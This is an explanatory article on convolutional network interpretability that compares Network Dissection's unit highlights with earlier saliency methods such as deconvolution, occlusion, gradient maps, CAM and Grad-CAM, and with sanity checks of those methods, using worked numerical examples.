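# What highlighted image regions explain about a convolutional network: Network Dissection compared with earlier saliency methods

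## What is there to explain inside a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. It works in layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers from those of the previous layer. A training procedure sets the weights in these computations, instead of a person writing the rules by hand. It adjusts the weights over many images that people have labelled, until the right category usually gets the highest score. Convolutional networks were the standard tool for image recognition through the 2010s and remain common, though a newer design, the transformer, has replaced them for some uses.

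Training a convolutional network produces a program that works but that nobody can simply read. Researchers have therefore tried to explain these networks through visual attribution, which marks the regions or pixels of a photograph that are related to what the network computes. Methods from 2013 to 2015, including deconvolution, gradient saliency and class activation maps, mark the pixels that affect a chosen output. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead highlights the places where one internal component of the network responds most strongly, and gives that component a name such as "lamp". The results look much alike, since both show a photograph with a bright patch on it. But the patches are computed from different numbers, and understanding the difference requires knowing where in the network those numbers come from.

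### From pixels to activation maps

A photograph of a bedroom with a lamp on the side table can serve as an example. A suitable network for it is the scene classifier in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). The classifier uses the design of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. It was trained on 2.4 million images from 205 scene categories, and its top prediction was correct for 50.0% of test images.

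The basic operation is convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides over the image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. Suppose the filter has three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1, and lies on a greyscale patch whose three columns have brightness 1, 1 and 9. Each row gives −1 + 0 + 9 = 8, so the total is 24. A patch of even brightness gives zero, and a patch with the bright column on the left (9, 1, 1) gives −24. This filter therefore responds to edges where dark turns to bright from left to right. In a real network, training sets the weights, and first-layer filters have separate weights for red, green and blue.

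The next step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so the 24 stays and the −24 becomes 0. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to one weighted sum. Pooling then shrinks the grid. Max-pooling, the usual kind, replaces each small window of values with its largest. A window holding 24, 0, 3 and 0 becomes a single 24, and the exact position of the edge within the window is lost.

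The grid of values that one filter produces for one image is an activation map. Filters in later layers read a small window of the activation maps below them instead of the pixels, so they respond to arrangements of earlier responses. According to *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the subject, the first layers pick up edges and simple textures and the last convolutional layers pick up objects or parts of objects. In the 2014 scene classifier, the maps become coarser as they become more numerous:

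| Layer | Number of filters or channels | Size of each map |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 |

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third is the channel, with one channel per filter. For a single photograph, the conv5 cube holds 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 values. An activation map is the set of values in one channel. The values at one position are the responses of all 256 filters there.

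In Network Dissection, a unit is one whole channel, meaning a single learned filter applied at every image position. Other papers use the word differently. In *Learned Features*, it can mean a neuron, a channel, an entire layer or a class output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the value at one position. Conv5 has 256 units if each channel counts as one, or 43,264 if each value does.

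### From activation maps to a class score

After pool5 the scene classifier has two fully connected layers of 4,096 values each, in which every value draws on all the values of the layer before, and then an output layer with one score per category. Some networks have a shorter ending that is easier to write down. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that boil each of the last activation maps down to one number and feed those numbers straight into the output layer. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$, then the unit's total and the score of class $c$ are

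$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

where $w_k^c$ is the learned weight of unit $k$ for class $c$. (The operation goes by the name of global average pooling. A sum differs from an average only by a constant factor, which the weights can absorb.)

Suppose there are just two units, one that responds to beds and one that responds to lamps, with totals of 30 and 20 on the bedroom photograph. With bedroom weights of 0.1 and 0.05, the bedroom score is 3 + 1 = 4. With dining-room weights of 0 and 0.1, the dining-room score is 0 + 2 = 2. The lamp unit's total is the same in both sums, but it adds twice as much to the wrong class as to the right one.

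A last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A bedroom score of 4 and a dining-room score of 2 become 88% and 12%. If the dining-room score fell to 1, the bedroom probability would rise to 95% even though the bedroom score hadn't changed. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they found that an image can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. They therefore used the score before the softmax, which is what "class score" usually means.

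The networks with fully connected layers have no such simple sum over units, because the responses pass through further weights and ReLUs, and one unit's effect on the class score can depend on the other units' responses.

### The gradient

Many visual attribution methods use the gradient of an output with respect to a pixel. This is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay the same. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the bedroom score by 0.02, the gradient is about 2. The output can also be something other than a class score. Luo and colleagues, for instance, took the gradient of a single value deep in the network.

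Back-propagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all pixels in a single pass from the output back through the layers, so there is no need to change the pixels one by one. At a ReLU, the gradient passes only where the input was positive. At a max-pooling window, it passes only to the position that supplied the maximum. Both conditions depend on the photograph, so the gradients do too.

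Simonyan and colleagues motivated the use of gradients with a linear model, one in which the class score is simply a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

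The weights $w$ in this approximation are the gradients. They measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. For example, if the score is 2a + 0.1b, where pixel a is 0 and pixel b is 100, the gradient is twenty times larger for a, but the whole score of 10 comes from b. The phrase "the pixels that matter for the score" could therefore refer to either sensitivity or contribution.

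### Why a deep value has no patch of its own

A value in the first layer depends on the few pixels under its filter. A value in a later layer depends on a window of values in the layer before it, and so on back to the image. The part of the image that can influence a value is called its receptive field.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the arithmetic. Let a layer have filters $k$ positions wide that move $s$ positions at each step (the stride). Then $r$ neighbouring values in that layer depend on

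$$s \cdot r + (k - s)$$

positions in the layer below. Three layers with filters three wide and a stride of one give 3, then 5, then 7 pixels. Strides make the region grow much faster. For AlexNet the result is a square 195 pixels on a side, while the receptive fields of neighbouring values lie only 32 pixels apart, so two neighbours share 163 of their 195 columns. A later network, ResNet-50, reaches 483 pixels, and in the most recent networks in their comparison the receptive field usually covers the entire image.

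It helps to draw the small case. Put seven pixels in a row and stack three layers on top, with every value the sum of the three values beneath it. The first layer then has five values, the second three and the third just one. Now count the routes from each pixel up to that top value. The pixels at the two ends have one route each, their neighbours three, the next ones six and the middle pixel seven:

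1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

All seven pixels feed the top value, the middle ones much more than the outer ones. If we add an eighth pixel on the right, the top layer gains a second value, which draws on pixels two to eight. Six of those seven pixels also feed the first value, so the strip can't be divided into separate pieces, one for each top value.

Luo and colleagues analyzed how those route counts change as layers are added. They showed that in simplified networks without ReLUs, influence over the receptive field approaches a bell curve that peaks in the middle. Simulated networks with ReLUs came close to the same shape. The width of the bell grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the pixels with real influence make up a shrinking share of the field. Measured receptive fields are also much smaller than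 the theoretical ones. Influence in a trained network also depends on the weights and the image, which the route counts don't account for.

So a high value near the lamp in a conv5 map may come partly from the side table, the wall and the edge of the bed. Its position in the grid shows where its receptive field is centred, but not which pixels in that field produced the response.

An activation map must be upsampled, or stretched to the size of the image, before it can be shown on top of a photograph. Bau and colleagues anchored each map value at the centre of its receptive field and used bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel an average of the nearest map values, weighted by distance. A pixel a quarter of the way from a value of 2 to a value of 6, for example, gets a 3. The stretched map looks smooth and detailed, but a 13 × 13 map still holds only 169 measurements, and the outline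 of a bright patch between them is interpolated. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues found that networks located objects better when their last maps were finer, so they removed layers from GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period, to get a 14 × 14 grid instead of the usual 7 × 7.

### Three questions about one bright patch

Show someone the bedroom photograph with a bright patch over the lamp, and they may take the patch as an answer to any of these questions:

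- Where in the image does the evidence for a class lie? The answer is a region, and it holds for one photograph and one class. The evidence for "bedroom" may lie mostly on the bed, and the evidence for "dining room" on the lamp.
- What does a unit respond to? The answer is a description that has to hold over many photographs, and no class comes into it. It need not be a single word, since some units respond to several unrelated things.
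- How does the network turn its units' responses into a prediction? The answer is an account of weights and combinations: which units count for a class, which count against it, and how they interact. It isn't a region at all.

Several papers make similar distinctions. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) divides the field into feature visualization, which generates examples of what a network or a part of it responds to, and attribution. The 2018 article by Olah and colleagues adds that feature visualization leaves open how a network combines the features it detects into later decisions. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes saliency maps, which concern where a network looks when it makes a decision, from dissection, which concerns what it is looking for, "and why". To investigate why, Bau,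 Zhu and colleagues switched units off and measured the damage, which goes well beyond highlighting image regions.

A picture of what a unit responds to can't show whether the response affected the score. In the two-unit example, setting the lamp unit's bedroom weight to zero removes its contribution to the bedroom score but leaves its highlight unchanged. As Olah and colleagues point out, a saliency map also can't show which detectors contributed most at each position, because it combines all the channels there. A bright lamp in a bedroom saliency map could reflect a unit for lamps, a unit for round shapes or twenty units with no obvious name.

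### Two meanings of "predicted label"

A saliency map scores every pixel of an image by its effect on a chosen output, usually a class score. A dissection highlight is the region where one unit's upsampled activation exceeds a high threshold, which is fixed for that unit across the whole dataset. Both kinds of picture tend to be labeled with a word, and authors have called the label a prediction in both cases.

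A "predicted label" can describe either a unit in the network or a whole image. Bau and colleagues use the term for the words that their procedure gives to units when they write that "the predicted labels match the human annotation well". In one of their examples, the procedure named a conv4 unit "crosswalk" and a human annotator named it "horizontal lines". Simonyan and colleagues drew their saliency maps for the "top-1 predicted class", the category with the highest score for the image. A claim that highlighted regions match the predicted label could therefore be about a unit labeled "lamp" or an image classified as "bedroom", and the two need different evidence. Checking the unit's label means comparing the regions with outlines of lamps that people have drawn, while checking the image's class means finding out whether the regions affected the bedroom score.

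The unambiguous terms are "concept label" for the word that Network Dissection assigns to a unit, and "predicted class" for the category that the network outputs for an image. A unit keeps the same concept label for every image, whereas the predicted class depends on the image.

In scene classifiers, a unit's concept label and the network's predicted class are fairly easy to keep apart. The network in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues has a unit with the concept label "airplane" but no "airplane" class, only scenes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway". The two are easier to confuse in object classifiers. *Learned Features* reports 95 units with the label "dog" in one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs whose categories include single breeds such as the briard. If one of those units highlights a briard's head, the concept label is "dog", and the predicted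 class may be "briard", another breed, or something that isn't a dog.

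## How did the earlier methods draw their maps?

Every earlier method needs a target, a single number inside the network for the picture to explain. The picture explains a unit if the target is a value in that unit's activation map, and a class if the target is a class score. Most of the methods accept either kind of target, so the method's name alone doesn't show whether a given picture explains a unit or a class.

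### Activation maximisation

The oldest method works without a photograph. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what a unit in a deep layer responds to. They could have looked through a dataset for the images that activate the unit most, but then someone has to decide how many images to keep, what they have in common and which part of each one matters. So they searched among all possible images, including ones that no camera ever took. If $h(x)$ is the unit's activation for an image $x$, the search is for

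$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

The condition under the "max" fixes the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without such a limit, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger.

The search starts with random noise. A program computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and rescales the image to the average norm of the dataset's images. It repeats these steps until the activation hardly rises any more. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the output is an artificial image. For a first-layer unit, this image is a copy of the filter. For example, an edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1 gives a pattern that is dark on the left and bright on the right.

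Erhan and colleagues tested the method on deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders, two older designs that can learn from unlabelled images, not on convolutional networks. They used small images of handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and patches of natural photographs (12 × 12 pixels). They ran the search from nine different noise images, and most runs for a given unit ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a unit in the third layer could easily have had many separate peaks. When they fed the patterns back into the network, each one mostly activated the unit it came from. However, the search no longer converged on a single pattern for patches of 20 × 20 pixels, so the result doesn't directly apply to full-size photographs.

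Simonyan and colleagues moved the method to a convolutional network for ImageNet and took a class score as the target. Instead of fixing the norm, they subtracted a penalty for it:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The resulting pictures combined several aspects of a class's appearance in one image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) extended the approach to each layer of a network and introduced further constraints that made the images easier to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives a general formula in which the target can be any neuron in any layer.

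Such constraints come from the researchers rather than the network, so a more recognisable image isn't necessarily a more accurate one. The method also can't explain what the network did with a particular photograph, because it doesn't use photographs.

### Deconvolution

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started from real photographs. Their method takes one value in a unit's activation map and traces it back to the pixels by running the network's operations in reverse:

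1. Run the photograph through the network. At every max-pooling window, record which position supplied the maximum. Zeiler and Fergus called these records "switches".
2. Choose one value in one activation map and set all the other values in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, with zeros in the rest of the window.
4. Rectify: set any negative values to zero.
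5. Filter: spread each value over the positions that the filter originally read, in proportion to the filter's weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the signal reaches the pixels.

Suppose a pooling window held 24, 0, 3 and 0 on the forward pass, so the switch records the first position. If a 2 reaches that window on the way back, unpooling turns it into 2, 0, 0 and 0. If the layer's filter has a row of weights −1, 0 and 1, filtering then spreads the 2 over three neighbouring positions as −2, 0 and 2.

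The output is a small picture that covers the receptive field of the chosen value and looks like a piece of the photograph with some structures stronger than others. To describe a whole unit, Zeiler and Fergus found the unit's nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation set and projected each one back separately. The pictures showed corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures such as meshes in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed grass in the background of each.

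Deconvolution in this form therefore explains a unit, but only one photograph at a time. Some of the evidence for the method came from using it to improve AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus found that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and that the second layer had regular artefacts. After they reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2, the artefacts disappeared and the network classified images more accurately. This is good evidence that the pictures help find faults in early layers, but it has little bearing on whether the pictures of whole objects in layer 5 are right.

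### Occlusion maps

To check the deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network again and recorded what changed. They then moved the square and repeated the test until it had covered every part of the image. For a photograph $I$, let $I_p$ be the same photograph with the square at position $p$. The occlusion map for a class $c$ is

$$O_c(p) = P_c(I_p)$$

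where $P_c$ is the probability of the class. Low values mark the places where covering the image hurts the prediction. Replacing $P_c$ with the total of one unit's activation map gives an occlusion map for that unit.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" compares an occlusion map with a deconvolution picture for three test images, each time using the layer-5 unit with the strongest response. The unit's activity dropped sharply when the occluding square covered the region shown in the picture, and the paper presents this as validation of the deconvolution method. Three images are a small sample, but the test is direct because it changes the input and measures the result.

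Zeiler and Fergus also used these images to compare the strongest unit with the class prediction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of several objects, the strongest unit responded to faces, but the prediction depended on the dog. Anyone who used the strongest unit to explain either prediction would have pointed to the wrong part of the image.

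Occlusion maps also have limits. If a photograph shows two beds and either would be enough for "bedroom", covering one at a time may change the probability very little. A falling probability can also mean that another class has gained. When the square covered the face of a pomeranian but left a ball visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". The map also depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The method is slow because every position of the square requires a new run of the network, so a grid of 50 × 50 positions takes 2,500 runs.

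### Gradient saliency

Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass. They took the class score as the target and computed its gradient with respect to every pixel of the photograph. A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest of the three after dropping the signs:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

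Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ its colour channel. A pixel with gradients of 0.5, −2 and 0.1 gets a value of 2. The map is the same size as the photograph, and its brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the class score most. The map discards the gradients' signs, so it doesn't show whether more light at a pixel would raise or lower the score.

The published maps explain a class, usually the one with the highest score. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. Their program took colours from the brightest 5% of the map as examples of the object and colours from the dimmest 30% as examples of the background. A segmentation algorithm used these colours to divide the photograph into object and background, and the program drew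 a box around the largest connected piece of the object. With five guesses per image, it failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from boxes that people drew. The network behind the maps had learned only from class names, yet its maps carried information about where objects were.

But the error rate also depends on the colour segmentation, which supplied much of the outline, and on whether the network named the object correctly. More seriously, a map can locate an object well without showing what the network used to recognise it. For example, a network might recognise boats mostly by the water around them. A map that correctly highlighted the water would then do worse in the challenge than one that wrongly highlighted the boat.

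### Three backward methods that differ at the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared deconvolution and gradient saliency layer by layer and found them almost identical, differing only in how they treat the signal at a ReLU. At a convolution, both methods pass the signal back through the same flipped filters. At a max-pooling window, both send it to the position that supplied the maximum.

A third variant came from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who called it guided backpropagation. Let $X$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the way up and $R$ the signal that returns to it on the way down. Write $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ for a factor that is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The three methods then pass on

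$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0)\\
\text{deconvolution:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)\\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0)\cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The gradient checks the forward input, deconvolution checks the returning signal, and guided backpropagation checks both. With three positions side by side:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
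|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $X$ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Returning signal $R$ | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvolution | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At position 1, the ReLU passed the 2 unchanged, and the −4 means that a slightly higher value would have lowered the target. The gradient keeps this negative influence, while the other two methods discard it. At position 2, the ReLU turned −1 into 0, so a slightly different value would have had no effect on the target, but deconvolution still passes the 5 back. At position 3, both the input to the ReLU and the influence were positive, so all three methods give the same result.

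Only the gradient gives the target's true sensitivity to small changes. Springenberg and colleagues noted that deconvolution and guided backpropagation compute an "imputed" version of it. Guided backpropagation removes every negative signal at every ReLU, so its map shows what supports the target but hides what counts against it. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) places all three methods in one class because they differ mainly in how they handle ReLUs.

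Because the deconvolution rule ignores the forward inputs, the photograph affects the backward pass only through the pooling switches. Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max-pooling, so it had no switches. For its first three layers, deconvolution could draw a unit's preferred pattern without any photograph, but in higher layers it no longer gave sharp, recognisable pictures. They suggested that a high-level unit responds to too many different images for a single pattern to represent it, so the method has to use a specific photograph. Guided backpropagation does this through the forward inputs, even in a network without switches.

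"Striving for Simplicity", which introduced guided backpropagation, compared its pictures with those from deconvolution and ordinary backpropagation, after replacing the trained network's strides with max-pooling to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvolution failed without them. The comparison might have been unfair to deconvolution because the network hadn't been trained with max-pooling, so the paper also tested a network that had, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. But the paper didn't measure whether the cleaner pictures described the network more accurately. Guided backpropagation deletes part of the signal, which could easily make a picture cleaner without making it more accurate.

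Springenberg and colleagues started their backward passes from single activations, so most of their pictures explain individual units. The ReLU rules can also be applied starting from a class score. When Selvaraju and colleagues used guided backpropagation from the "dog" and "cat" scores for a photograph of both animals, the two pictures were nearly identical.

### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) uses no backward pass. Zhou and colleagues developed it for the networks with the shorter ending, in which a class score is the weighted sum of the units' totals. Multiplying each activation by its unit's weight before the totals are formed gives the same score, and so does adding over the units first and the positions second:

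$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{x,y} w_k^c f_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad \text{where} \quad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The grid $M_c(x,y)$ is the class activation map. Each value is the sum of all units' activations at that position, weighted by how much each unit counts for the class. A program then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.

Suppose the totals of 30 and 20 in the earlier two-unit example come from a 2 × 2 grid. The bed unit has a 10 at the bottom left and a 20 at the bottom right, and the lamp unit has a 20 at the top left. All other values are zero. The class weights are still 0.1 and 0.05 for "bedroom", and 0 and 0.1 for "dining room".

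| Position | Bed unit | Lamp unit | Bedroom map | Dining-room map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The values in each map add up to the class score, so each value is a contribution to that score, whereas a gradient map shows only sensitivity. The same photograph gives a different map for each class. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. However, the sum is exact only on the coarse grid. Each grid value depends on a large receptive field, so the map doesn't divide the score among the pixels.

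A class activation map explains one class, and the weights used to compute it also rank the network's units by their importance to that class. In a scene classifier, units that responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces were important for "living room".

To draw their maps, Zhou and colleagues had to change the network. They removed the fully connected layers from standard classifiers, added a new convolutional layer and average pooling, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. The maps therefore explain these modified networks, not the originals. The share of images for which the top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet lowered its share to 44.9%.

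Their main evidence was again localisation. They kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With five guesses on the ImageNet validation set, the modified GoogLeNet failed on 43.0% of images, compared with 50.6% for gradient saliency on the original GoogLeNet. Replacing average pooling with max-pooling raised the error to 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to training, where an average keeps growing as the network finds more parts of the object but a maximum depends on one strong position.

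They also tested the maps on 200 species of birds. In 41.0% of images, a box drawn from the map matched the bird with an intersection over union (IoU, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.5, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes raised species recognition accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%, so the crops must have kept much of what the classifier needed. This result is closer to evidence about the prediction than the box score alone.

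### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted class activation maps for networks with any kind of ending, including fully connected layers. Such networks have no single weight that connects a unit to a class. Grad-CAM therefore computes a substitute from gradients. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of a convolutional layer with $Z$ positions, and $y^c$ is the class score, the weight is

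$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This is the average sensitivity of the class score to the unit's activations. The map is the weighted sum of all activation maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In a network that sums its last activation maps, raising unit $k$ by 1 at any position raises the score by $w_k^c$. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c$ at every position in that unit's map, and its average is also $w_k^c$. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as CAM, apart from the final ReLU.

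In other networks the gradients can differ from position to position, and averaging them loses information. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 at one position and 0 at another, with gradients of 0.4 and −0.4. The average gradient is zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the map, even though the class score was sensitive to it where it was active. For the same reason, a Grad-CAM map needn't add up to the class score.

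The final ReLU keeps only regions that support the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that negative regions probably belong to other classes in the image, and leaving them in raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also found that using the deconvolution rule for ReLUs in the backward pass raised the error to 83.95%. The guided rule lowered it slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but made the maps for different classes harder to tell apart. The localisation test barely measures that fault because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class.

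Grad-CAM usually explains a class, but its target can be any output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption. On the ImageNet validation set, Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with earlier methods for VGG-16, a version of VGGnet. The figures are error rates in per cent:

| Method | Localisation, one guess | Localisation, five guesses | Classification, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
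| CAM, on the modified network | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |

Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM and left the classifier as it was.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness, meaning how far a map reflects what the network computes, by comparing each method's maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all positions in the same order, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the most faithful of the existing methods. That ordering may be right, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and the maps often highlight different regions from the occlusion maps.

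A Grad-CAM map is too coarse to show details such as a cat's stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation picture and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They took photographs that contained two kinds of object, made pictures from them with Guided Grad-CAM and with guided backpropagation alone, and asked 43 online workers which object each picture depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%.

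Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping each class the same size, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps had revealed a real fault, though counting the men and women in the training pictures would also have shown the imbalance.

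Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still fell on the dog and the cat, which they presented as robustness. But the network gave "boxer" a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰. A map can thus mark a sensible region for a class to which the network gives almost no probability, and in this case the maps for the two animals did not show why the network predicted "airliner".

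## How far can the earlier saliency maps be trusted?

Saliency maps can't be checked directly against the network's real reasons for its prediction, because nobody has a list of those reasons. Researchers have therefore tested the maps indirectly, by altering the network, the class or the photograph in a known way and checking whether the map changes or stays the same as expected.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

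A network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing them with random numbers leaves it unable to recognise anything, so a map that explains the network should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They drew maps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, then randomised its weights in 17 steps from the output down to the first layer, redrawing the maps after each step and comparing them with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

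The maps from gradient saliency and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, however much of the network was random.

Two newer methods gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For the earlier score of 2a + 0.1b, with a at 0 and b at 100, it gives 0 for a and 10 for b, which are contributions rather than sensitivities. Integrated gradients compares the photograph $x$ with a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight path between them:

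$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

Because both methods multiply by something taken from the photograph, their maps of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had become random. But the signs of the values were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs and dropped to zero almost immediately if they kept them.

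In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until their predictions matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised the labels and does no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, and its Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Its guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted one as an explanation.

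The maps from guided backpropagation also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues showed how a saliency map can resemble one, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearest ReLUs are active. In a region of even brightness, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs and so the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the map shows outlines even if the filter is random.

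A test like this can only rule methods out, because a program that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise every time would pass it. Grad-CAM passed, but that doesn't guarantee that its maps can be trusted. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that Viering and colleagues could alter these maps arbitrarily by slightly changing a network's architecture.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

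Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyzed guided backpropagation in a random-weight network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. They proved that if the convolutional layer has enough filters, the guided backpropagation picture for any class is approximately the original photograph. The gradient and deconvolution pictures are approximately random noise.

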